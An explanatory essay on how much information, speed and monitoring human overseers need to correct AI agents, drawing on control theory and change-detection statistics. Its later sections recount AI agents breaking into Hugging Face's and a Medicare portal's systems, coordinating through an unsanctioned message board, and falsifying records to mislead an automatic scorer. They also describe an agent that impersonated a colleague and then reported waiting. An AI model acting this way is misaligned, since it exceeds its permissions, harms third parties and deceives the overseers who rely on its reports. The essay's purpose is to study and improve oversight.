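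Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a formal reason why stopping takes so little information. They call control *open-loop* when the action does not depend on the state of the system. Their example is a hand brake, which a driver can pull without knowing the car's speed or position. Similarly, a harness can cut off an agent's tools without a record of what the agent has done. A brake is a *many-to-one* action because it takes many states to one or a few. The responses in Ashby's game are *one-to-one*. The same response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances, so the regulator has to match its response to the disturbance.

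Choosing when to stop does take information. If one step in 200 is an error, a perfect series of continue and stop signals carries about nine bits an hour, roughly what a fast typist sends in a second. But to send them, the reviewer has to read all 200 steps and recognise the bad one, so a stop button greatly reduces how much the reviewer must send to the agent but does little to reduce how much they must take in.

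The stop also has to come before the harm and leave the system in an acceptable state, which a half-moved database may not be. Developers can make stopping safer by having the agent work on a copy of the billing system, which a person later puts into service. They can also have the harness enforce the stop, because a model that receives "stop" only as text may keep going. With these precautions, a stop command is enough to handle most errors in ordinary office and coding work, but not for an agent that runs something that has to keep operating, such as a power grid.

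A reviewer who can only accept or reject an agent's results can sometimes still get the task done. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. Its environment is far more varied than its responses, but random movement normally brings it to a favourable place. Similarly, a reviewer can reject a result and tell the agent to try again. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the agent needs 20 attempts on average, and the reviewer never has to explain what was wrong. This works only if the attempts differ, the failures do no harm and the reviewer can recognise a good result.

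### What the overseer has to know

A response is useful only if the overseer knows when to give it. Touchette and Lloyd's main result puts a number on this. They first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and it applies to linear and nonlinear systems alike:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action the controller chooses. ΔH_closed is the fall in entropy under *closed-loop* control, in which the action depends on the state. ΔH_open is the largest fall possible under open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the state. I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between state and action, the number of bits that knowing one would reveal about the other. So for each bit of information the controller uses about the state, it can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best open-loop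 action would remove.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a two-state system whose controller can only flip the state or leave it alone. Suppose a setting in the billing software is equally likely to be on or off, and the reviewer wants it off. Flipping it without looking leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. A reviewer who looks first gains one bit and can always leave the setting off. If the reviewer relies on a summary that is right nine times in ten, the summary supplies 0.53 bits, and the setting ends up wrong one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The reviewer would not need to look if a command could turn the setting off regardless of its current state. Such a command is many-to-one, so it raises ΔH_open to one bit.

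The same inequality applies to Ashby's example. If blind action cannot reduce entropy, all the reduction has to come from I(X;C), and a choice between two responses can carry at most one bit about the state. Uncertainty about the error therefore falls from 4.3 bits to 3.3 at best, and by less if the reviewer's choices depend only loosely on what the agent did. For a reviewer who approves everything, I(X;C) is zero however carefully they read the log, because I(X;C) includes only knowledge that affects the choice of action.

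*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem on the forum LessWrong, shows how far below the limit a controller can fall. In the guide's game, a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the computer's digits can reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one digit reduces it to 4.85, two to about 4.6, four to 2.8, and all five to zero. Partial knowledge helps little because only an exact match changes the output. A reviewer who knows which service an agent has misconfigured, but not which setting is wrong, may be in a similar position.

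Full knowledge doesn't guarantee a good result either. A player who sees all five digits but submits the opposite of each leaves the full 5 bits of entropy, which is worse than the result of a player who sees nothing and chooses sensibly.

The guide compares blind control to earplugs, which block sound without measuring it, and closed-loop control to noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse. An agent's permissions are blind control, and a reviewer's corrections are closed-loop control. A company therefore can't conclude from a clean record that its reviewers are doing anything useful, since the permissions alone may have prevented every accident. Under the theorem, the company can infer that the reviewers used information about the agent only if the results are better than any fixed set of rules could have produced.

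The theorem is limited in two ways. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that it covers only a single action, but also refers to similar results for repeated actions. The theorem also concerns entropy, which measures how predictable an outcome is rather than how good it is, so an agent that deletes the customer database on every run has an entropy of zero.

### Errors that grow

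Errors in an agent's work can also spread, unlike the ones considered so far, which stayed the same size until someone dealt with them. A wrong tax rate in a shared file affects every part of the program that reads the file, and the agent may then change other files to match the wrong rate. Control engineers have a theorem for systems whose deviations grow unless someone corrects them.

The theorem concerns *linear* systems, in which each step combines the numbers describing the system in fixed proportions. The system's *eigenvalues* are the factors by which deviations grow or shrink at each step, one factor for each independent direction. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is greater than 1. The *data-rate theorem* states that a controller can keep the deviations from growing without limit only if the feedback carries more bits per step than

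log2|λ1| + log2|λ2| + …,

where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. Deviations that shrink by themselves require no feedback, while the requirements of unstable ones add up. An agent with five independent jobs whose errors each double at every step needs more than five bits of feedback a step.

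For a single variable, the theorem follows from an argument about widths that Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity*, set out. Let X be the deviation, U the correction and W a new disturbance, so that

next X = λX + U + W, with λ greater than 1.

Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies somewhere in a range of width Δ. One step stretches the range to λΔ. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R equal parts of the stretched range, and the controller applies the correction that moves that part back to the centre. The range is now λΔ/2^R wide. The disturbance can fall anywhere in a range of width Ω, so it adds Ω to the total. The range stops growing if

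λΔ/2^R + Ω ≤ Δ.

A width Δ can satisfy this only when 2^R > λ, or equivalently R > log2 λ. A cleverer code doesn't help, because after t steps the messages can distinguish at most 2^(Rt) cases, while the range has grown by a factor of λ^t. If λ exceeds 2^R, the uncertainty within an average case keeps growing.

In Sahai and Mitter's example, the deviation grows by half at each step, and the disturbance range has a width of 1. The link carries one bit per step, more than the required 0.58. The bit indicates only whether the deviation is above zero, and the controller pushes the other way by 1.5. This rule keeps the deviation between −2 and 2 forever. Control is much looser when the rate is barely above the minimum. With the same one-bit link and a growth factor of 1.99, the smallest range that satisfies the inequality is 200 wide.

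For the coding agent, suppose the deviation is the number of wrong invoices. The table shows the feedback rate that a controller has to exceed when the agent runs at its usual 200 steps an hour and when it runs at 20 steps a second.

| Growth of the deviation at each step | Bits per step | At 200 steps an hour | At 20 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 2.9 bits an hour | 0.29 bits a second |
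| 10% | 0.14 | 28 bits an hour | 2.8 bits a second |
| 50% | 0.58 | 117 bits an hour | 12 bits a second |
| Doubling | 1 | 200 bits an hour | 20 bits a second |
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 664 bits an hour | 66 bits a second |

A person can send about 10 bits of information a second. If an agent takes 200 steps an hour, correcting an error that grows tenfold with each step requires less than a fifth of a bit a second. If it takes 20 steps a second, correcting an error that only doubles with each step requires more than the person can send.

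The form of the feedback matters as much as the speed. Even with the slower agent, the reviewer's 120 yes-or-no answers an hour carry too few bits to correct an error that doubles each step. If the reviewer approves 95% of the time, the answers carry about 34 bits an hour, which is enough for an error that grows 10% a step but not for one that grows 50%. The same reviewer could meet any of the hourly rates in the table by typing instructions for a minute or two each hour, if they knew what to type.

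### Corrections that arrive late

The range argument assumes that each correction takes effect at the next step. Sahai and Mitter show that a fixed, known delay leaves the required rate unchanged, because messages still arrive just as often. But the deviation keeps growing until the correction arrives, so a delay of v steps multiplies the limit on the deviation by λ^v. If errors double at each step and corrections arrive ten steps late, the required rate is still just over one bit a step, but the limit rises 1,024-fold. Oversight that would have limited the damage to one wrong invoice without the delay may now allow about a thousand.

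A controller that reviews the system in batches of n steps needs the same average rate of information as one that reviews every step, so each review must supply n times as many bits. Between reviews, the deviation can grow by a factor of λ^n, where λ is its growth factor per step. If the error doubles every step, a review every ten steps must supply more than ten bits, but a single "approve" or "reject" supplies at most one.

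"Stable" in these theorems means that the deviation stays below some finite limit, which may be far too high for any practical purpose. If the errors of the agent that runs at 20 steps a second grow by 1% a step, the required feedback is 0.29 bits a second, which a person can easily provide. But a reviewer who takes 30 seconds to respond is 600 steps late, and by then the error has grown about 390-fold, so the reviewer cannot keep errors small despite having enough bandwidth.

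Delay does more harm when the size of each correction is limited. Suppose the number of wrong invoices doubles at each step and the overseer's staff can repair at most 100 per step. If 90 are wrong, the number doubles to 180, and repairs cut it to 80. If 110 are wrong, it doubles to 220, repairs cut it only to 120, and the staff never catch up. Sahai and Mitter show that with such a limit, average reliability is no longer enough, and the link must be able to carry the required rate with no errors at all.

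A temporary stop is useful here even to an overseer who wants the task done, because the deviation stops growing while the agent waits. The overseer can then spend ten minutes finding the right remedy, and can send the 4.3 bits that identify one of 20 remedies at any speed. Stopping delays the task, and a faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting. An agent that takes 20 steps a second and makes an error every 200 steps stops after every ten seconds of work. If each diagnosis takes ten minutes, the agent works less than 2% of the time.

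### Corrections that sometimes fail

Real overseers miss things, and some messages get lost. Channel capacity accounts for such losses in ordinary communication, where the sender can spread a message over a long transmission and the receiver can wait for enough of it to arrive. Someone correcting an unstable system can't wait, because the error grows in the meantime.

Sahai and Mitter use a link that delivers any number perfectly half the time and nothing the other half to demonstrate the problem. A single number can have endlessly many digits, so the link's capacity is infinite. They use it to control a system whose deviation grows by half at each step. Each message that arrives lets the controller cancel the deviation completely, but the deviation grows during a run of failures, and longer runs do much more damage. The average deviation stays bounded because each further failure multiplies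 the deviation by 1.5 but has only a one-half chance of happening, and 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75, which is less than 1. The average squared deviation grows without limit because 1.5² × 0.5 is 1.125, which is more than 1. The link is therefore adequate for someone who cares about average damage but not for someone more concerned about rare disasters.

If an error doubles at each step and a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it each time, the average damage has no upper limit. Each further miss is half as likely as the last but doubles the damage, so every possible length of delay adds about the same amount to the average.

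*Anytime capacity* is Sahai and Mitter's measure of whether a link is fast and reliable enough. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of everything the sender has sent, and the chance of a remaining mistake about any message at least d steps old must be no more than

K × 2^(−αd),

where K is a constant and α measures how fast the mistakes disappear. The anytime capacity for a given α is the highest rate at which some code achieves this. To keep the average of the deviation raised to the power η finite, the link's anytime capacity at α = η log2 λ has to be at least log2 λ. If an error doubles at each step and the overseer cares about average damage, η is 1, and the chance of an uncorrected mistake has to halve with each step. If the overseer cares about the average square, it has to fall to a quarter.

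In the main case, their results assume that the sender can see what the receiver received. For an overseer, that means checking whether a correction got through. Without this feedback, anytime capacity tends to be considerably lower.

Even over a good link, very large deviations can occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. Sahai and Mitter prove that if no code can make a link completely free of error, the chance of a deviation larger than m falls no faster than some power of m. An overseer who estimates the worst case from a month without large deviations may therefore underestimate it badly.

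They also compare the controller with a passive observer who watches the same system through an equally unreliable link. The observer's errors stay limited because a wrong estimate doesn't affect what the system does next, whereas a controller's mistake changes the next state and makes the next correction harder. An auditor who reads half of the log entries after a run is like the passive observer and can estimate tolerably well how many invoices are wrong, but a reviewer who misses half of the errors during the run may face a rapidly growing number of them. A sample large enough for an audit may therefore be too small for live control.

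A correction may also reach the agent but fail to work. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) study a controller that sees the system well but whose commands have unpredictable effects. They define control capacity as the highest rate, in bits, at which such a controller can remove uncertainty, and show that it must exceed the logarithm of the error's growth factor to keep the error under control. In the simplest case, a command either works fully or does nothing. For an error that doubles at each step, their formula requires commands to work more than half the time to keep the average deviation finite, and more than three quarters of the time to keep the average squared deviation finite. Better coding does not help, because the failure occurs when the command is carried out. Similarly, if an agent's repair tool fails on every third attempt, a clearer instruction from the reviewer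 won't make it more reliable.

### From linear systems to AI agents

The doubling in these examples is an assumption. An AI agent is not a linear system with eigenvalues that someone could read from its log, and some errors, such as a wrong tax rate, spread further than others, such as a spelling mistake in a comment. A company would have to measure how errors grow in its own agents' work before using any row of the table.

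The counting argument also applies to nonlinear systems. Kawan and Yüksel explain that a controller with n bits can distinguish at most 2^n states and so can choose among at most 2^n inputs. For nonlinear systems without noise, researchers use *invariance entropy*, the lowest average data rate at which a controller can keep the system inside a chosen set of states. This is closer to an overseer's goal of keeping the agent's work within acceptable limits rather than on one exact path. But Kawan and Yüksel stress that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it overall are fundamentally different problems. Their bounds on the data rate depend on where the system spends its time. By analogy, the same agent might need almost no feedback while it writes documentation and a great deal while it changes live payment software.

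The data-rate theorem also assumes that disturbances can take any value within their range. Sahai and Mitter describe an exception. Deviations grow fourfold at each step, which would normally require two bits per step, but the disturbance is always +1 or −1. One bit is then enough, because the controller only has to learn which of the two occurred. An agent that goes wrong in a few familiar ways is likewise easier to correct than one would expect from the growth of its errors alone.

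Agents also correct themselves, as when a coding agent repairs code that failed its tests. In the linear model, this lowers the growth factor. If errors double at each step but the agent's own checks then remove 45% of the total, growth falls to 10% per step, and the required feedback drops from 200 bits an hour to 28. If the checks remove more than half, the errors die out without an overseer. But an agent corrects only the errors its checks detect. If it has misunderstood the task, it may write tests that confirm the misunderstanding, and the overseer has to supply all the information needed to correct it.

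The theorems assume that the measurements are trustworthy. Sahai and Mitter allow for noise in the observations, but only up to a known maximum size. Their results don't cover an agent that writes its own progress report, because the report can be wrong by any amount or leave out the step that matters. A log that the harness writes fits the theory better.

"Variety" is also easy to confuse with capability. If a weak coding agent makes 20 kinds of error and a strong one makes three, the overseer needs fewer kinds of response to correct the strong agent, though each of its errors might do more harm. Chin and colleagues argue that even AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, because disruption is enough without the AI gaining control itself.

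In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) use Ashby's law as a test for companies that run agents. To pass, human variety multiplied by the gain from tools that extend what people can handle must at least equal the agents' peak behavioural variety. They conclude that human oversight without such tools fails for structural reasons. They also describe a paradox: the better a company automates the launch of new agents, the faster the interactions among those agents exceed its capacity for oversight.

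The inequality is useful for drawing attention to how many responses a reviewer has, but that number should not be compared with the variety of the agent's behaviour. Ashby's law concerns disturbances that need different responses, and most differences in an agent's behaviour do not need different responses. The coding agent has about 10^13 possible ten-step sequences, yet a reviewer who can safely stop it can deal with all of them using two responses, stopping it or letting it continue. Unaided people must fail when many errors need separate remedies, stopping is unacceptable and the errors come faster than people can answer, but the number of things an agent can do does not by itself show that they must fail.

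One limit applies even to overseers much quicker and better informed than people. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) derives a minimum error for any controller that responds only to what has already happened, including one based on machine learning. Neither the controller nor the system has to be linear. The minimum depends only on how unpredictable the next disturbance is, given the earlier ones. If the next disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 1, whatever came before, the largest error is at least one half. The limit applies to an overseer who watches an agent live, because they see a surprising action only after the agent has taken it, but not to a reviewer who must approve each action before it takes effect.

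## How long a correction takes to arrive

The delay between an agent's action and its correction has several parts. The harness has to log the action, and a person or an automated monitor has to notice that it is wrong. The alert then waits until a person is free. That person has to work out what happened and choose a response, which then has to reach the agent and stop it.

Suppose an automated monitor, a program that checks the log and raises alerts, watches the coding agent that takes 200 actions an hour. The delay might break down like this:

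| Part of the delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Logging | 5 seconds |
| Detection | 1 minute |
| Waiting for a person | 2 minutes |
| Understanding | 75 seconds |
| Deciding | 30 seconds |
| The stop taking effect | 10 seconds |
| Total | 5 minutes |

The figures are invented, but they show how a company can misjudge its own delay. If it times its staff from when they open an alert, it records 105 seconds and misses nearly two thirds of the total. The parts of the delay also need different remedies. Adding reviewers shortens the wait for a person, by an amount that depends on how alerts queue, but does not help with a fault that the monitor hasn't yet detected.

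### What the agent does in the meantime

*Exposure* is the number of actions an agent takes before a correction reaches it:

exposure = action rate × delay.

| Delay | One agent | A thousand agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 | 1,700 |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 16,700 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 200,000 |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 4.8 million |

The right-hand column applies when all thousand agents share a fault, such as a wrong instruction in a template they all use. If only one agent has gone wrong, it still performs 17 actions in five minutes, although finding it among the others may take longer.

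The time an agent runs before it is corrected is a poor measure of the harm it does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. If the actions were evenly spaced, the agent had done both within about four minutes. A correction after five minutes would have been too late to prevent either, though it would have avoided much of the pointless waiting.

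When actions are reversible, a late correction mostly wastes time. If the coding agent makes 17 bad edits to files under version control, a programmer can restore the old files with one command and lose only five minutes of the agent's work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts work in a test environment as reversible, and financial transfers, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible. Actions through another company's service fall in between, because that company decides whether and for how long a customer can cancel. Undoing can also go wrong because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat actions, including payments.

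Oversight fails when a single action does irreversible harm and the correction arrives afterwards. If the agent's first mistake is to email the customer list to a stranger, a correction five seconds later is as useless as one five minutes later. Cutting the delay helps only if there is a warning sign before the harmful action. If an agent reads the password file at step nine and uploads data at step eleven, 36 seconds later, an overseer who responds five minutes after step nine is more than four minutes too late. TinyFish, in a company publication on agent design, calls the last moment when a person can still change the outcome the "intervention horizon". Escalation avoids the problem because the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts.

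The chance of irreversible harm grows with the number of actions an agent takes before a correction arrives. If one in 1,000 actions by a faulty agent does irreversible harm, 17 actions in five minutes carry a risk of about 1.7%. A thousand agents with the same fault would do such harm about 17 times in those five minutes. If the error also grows over time, the data-rate theorem gives the rate of feedback needed to contain it, and the delay determines how large it gets before the first correction.

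### Noticing that something has changed

One minute for detection is optimistic if the error has no immediate symptoms. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom appeared was 67% of the run's length. For the coding agent on a 400-step job, that gap would last 80 minutes. The comparison is rough because most of the study's runs were far shorter than 400 steps.

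In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. A language model did the labelling, so these figures call for some caution. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents catch their errors in time. Still, the results suggest that evidence of an error is often in the log long before anyone uses it.

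Evidence of a fault may also be spread over many actions. Suppose 10% of the coding agent's commands fail when it is working normally, and 21% fail once it has misunderstood the job. One failed command is weak evidence of a misunderstanding, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence and decide when it has enough.

The *CUSUM* ("cumulative sum") *test*, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for inspecting factory output, does this with a running total. The monitor scores each action by dividing its probability under a faulty agent by its probability under a normal one, then taking the natural logarithm. A failed command scores ln(0.21/0.10), or +0.74, and a successful one scores ln(0.79/0.90), or −0.13. The monitor adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

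While the agent works normally, the scores average slightly less than zero and the total stays low. Once the agent goes wrong, the scores average about +0.05, so the total reaches the threshold h after about h/0.05 actions. This average is the information each action gives about the change, in *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits.

A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm, but also more false ones. When the total reaches h, the recent actions are e^h times likelier from a faulty agent than from a normal one. From any given starting point, a normal agent has at most a one in e^h chance of producing evidence that strong, because otherwise the faulty agent's chance of producing it would exceed 1. False alarms therefore come about once in e^h actions or less often. A company that will accept one in 10,000 actions can set h to ln 10,000, or 9.2. In general,

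expected delay in actions ≈ ln(mean actions between false alarms) / information per action.

With one false alarm per 10,000 actions and 0.05 nats per action, detection takes about 184 actions, or 55 minutes for the coding agent. Fewer false alarms mean later detection:

| Mean actions between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Actions until detection | Minutes until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
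| 100 | 30 minutes | 92 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 138 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 50 hours | 184 | 55 |
| 100,000 | 3 weeks | 230 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 months | 276 | 83 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays detection by another 46 actions, or about 14 minutes. That is a fairly good trade for one agent. With a thousand agents, however, one false alarm per 10,000 actions adds up to 20 false alarms an hour. To get that down to one a day, the company has to set the threshold for one false alarm per 4.8 million actions, and detection then takes 92 minutes.

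Better evidence shortens the delay much more than tolerating more false alarms does. Allowing a false alarm in one of every 100 actions instead of one in 10,000 only halves the delay. If the monitor could also see which files the agent opens, and this raised the information to 0.5 nats per action, it would detect the fault in 18 actions, or under six minutes, with no extra false alarms. A single action can trigger the alarm if a faulty agent is 10,000 times as likely to take it as a working one, because that action scores 9.2.

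The test needs the same number of actions whatever the agent's speed, and an agent that takes 20 actions a second completes 184 in about nine seconds. The rest of the delay, four minutes in the example, lets that agent take another 4,800 actions, compared with 13 for the coding agent. Improving detection is therefore more useful for the slower coding agent, while the fast agent needs a stop that the alarm triggers automatically, without waiting for a person.

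CUSUM works best when the designer knows what faulty behaviour looks like, and when the change is sudden and lasts. If an agent makes one improper upload and then returns to normal, its running total may never reach the threshold. If a faulty agent's logged actions look exactly like a normal one's, they give no information about the fault, and no test on that log can detect it, however many false alarms are allowed.

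### People who have to catch up

Traffic researchers have measured how long people take to respond when an automatic system signals them to take over. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's signal and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees.

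An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which the review draws on, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four car makers on 1,143 takeovers give a much lower average, 1.14 seconds, so results from driving simulators may not apply on the road. Some drivers also need far longer than average, and a car that allows only for the average time puts them in danger.

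Drivers can begin steering before they understand the traffic. TinyFish describes a simulator experiment with 79 people. Drivers who had been absorbed in a text or a film took hold of the wheel as quickly as drivers who had been watching the traffic, but they then strayed eight or nine centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a study of how long drivers take to settle after a takeover, cites several other experiments in which reaction time alone was not enough to judge the quality of the takeover.

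Liang and colleagues therefore recommend that cars allow a buffer on top of the expected takeover time. They subtracted the average takeover time from the total time that ten studies recommended, and found a mean buffer of 6 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This ratio is uncertain because, in eight of the ten studies, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time tested, so the buffer partly reflects which times the experimenters chose.

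Drivers who get very little warning react quickly but drive poorly. A longer warning isn't always better, though, because drivers who are asked to take over long before they can see a reason may assume it's a false alarm and ignore the request.

Drivers' response times don't apply directly to someone overseeing an agent. A reviewer almost certainly needs longer than a driver, who can look up and see the road, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the situation from a log. In both jobs, though, people probably respond before they understand what is happening. A reviewer who presses "continue" ten seconds after every alert will have excellent response times in a company's statistics, but may have no idea what the agent was doing.

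Unlike drivers, reviewers can often catch up while a harness pauses the agent. If the coding agent pauses automatically at each alert, only logging, detection and the stop itself count towards exposure. In the example these take 75 seconds, so the agent takes about four further actions instead of 17. The agent also pauses at each false alarm, which matters little for one agent with a false alarm every 50 hours. With a thousand agents and 20 false alarms an hour, a reviewer who needs 105 seconds for each would spend 35 minutes of every hour on false alarms. TinyFish adds that designers should decide in advance whether the agent stays paused, continues with fewer permissions or returns to an earlier state if nobody answers.

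### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first warnings came well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using a makeshift message board and had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected internal server offline the same day, but resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

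Detection had therefore worked more than once before the attack began. The response was delayed because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board was or why it mattered that agents were writing to each other. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

New evaluations started on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A new message board appeared that evening, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly nine a minute. Spending 30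 seconds on each would have taken one reviewer over 580 hours.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters. About 700 agents took part. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and later recovered records of 17,613 actions, the earliest from 9 July. A thousand agents working at the coding agent's pace would take that many actions in a little over five minutes.

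Human intervention was only one reason the attack on Hugging Face slowed. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped significantly by the morning of 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified, and because the attack had yielded little the agents could use.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible only after an alert about separate activity on 19 July and a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

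Stopping the work completely took several more days. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

The independent investigators' full account took even longer. They published it on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. They had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, with access to more than a thousand transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. The agents did this to mislead the evaluation's automatic scorer, but a falsified record also delays human investigators.

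### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, another internal OpenAI agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

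| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email |
| 14 September | They begin checking the claim, after a weekend |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
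| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI recorded the incident after 54 days and emailed the agency 29 days later. The email then went unread for 35 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

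Exposure is of little use for assessing this incident, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access. The delay still mattered because the portal stayed online with the same weakness for another 88 days, open to other agents and to human attackers.

OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The account it gave after this delay was still inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. But its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI also apologised in the statement for its handling of the response.

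Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it is better to warn those affected early, even with partial information. The Medicare case supports him, because a brief warning in August would have let the agency take the portal offline about a month sooner.

### Detecting, attributing and reporting

Discovering a problem, finding out whose agent caused it, and telling the people affected can each take days or weeks. The slowest step was different in the two incidents.

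| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| First organisation to act on it or record it | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI recognises its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Longest wait | Attribution, 7 days | Detection, 54 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within about two days and could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not end their runs. OpenAI could have ended the runs, but did not yet know the agents were responsible. Attribution matters because a stop command has to go to whoever controls the agent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the incident in its own records, so attribution took no extra time, but OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency.

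Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a questioner that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's government has also asked why its own systems missed it.

Searching old records for such incidents is slow and expensive. By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had by then notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

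OpenAI has since added monitoring that raises an alarm during a run if a model makes unauthorised contact with the internet. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this and other changes let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on 83 days if the 48 hours began when the agent gained access, but if they began when OpenAI discovered the hack, the figure shows only that it reported the hack faster.

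In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says these include mandatory reports from AI companies about misbehaving agents. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines, and creates no duty and sets no start date. A deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare incident on the day it recorded it, Services Australia would have heard 29 days earlier, but still 54 days after the agent gained access.

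## How much agent work a person can review

The delay breakdown for the coding agent allowed two minutes for a person to become free. The actual wait depends on how busy the person is, and it rises steeply as their workload approaches the most they can handle.

### How a review queue grows

The reviewer in the example needs 30 seconds to check an action and so can check 120 an hour. If the coding agent sends all 200 of its hourly actions for review and keeps working in the meantime, the backlog grows by 80 an hour. At the end of an eight-hour day, 640 actions are waiting, and clearing them would take another five hours and 20 minutes. To keep up, the reviewer would have to check each action in 18 seconds without a break.

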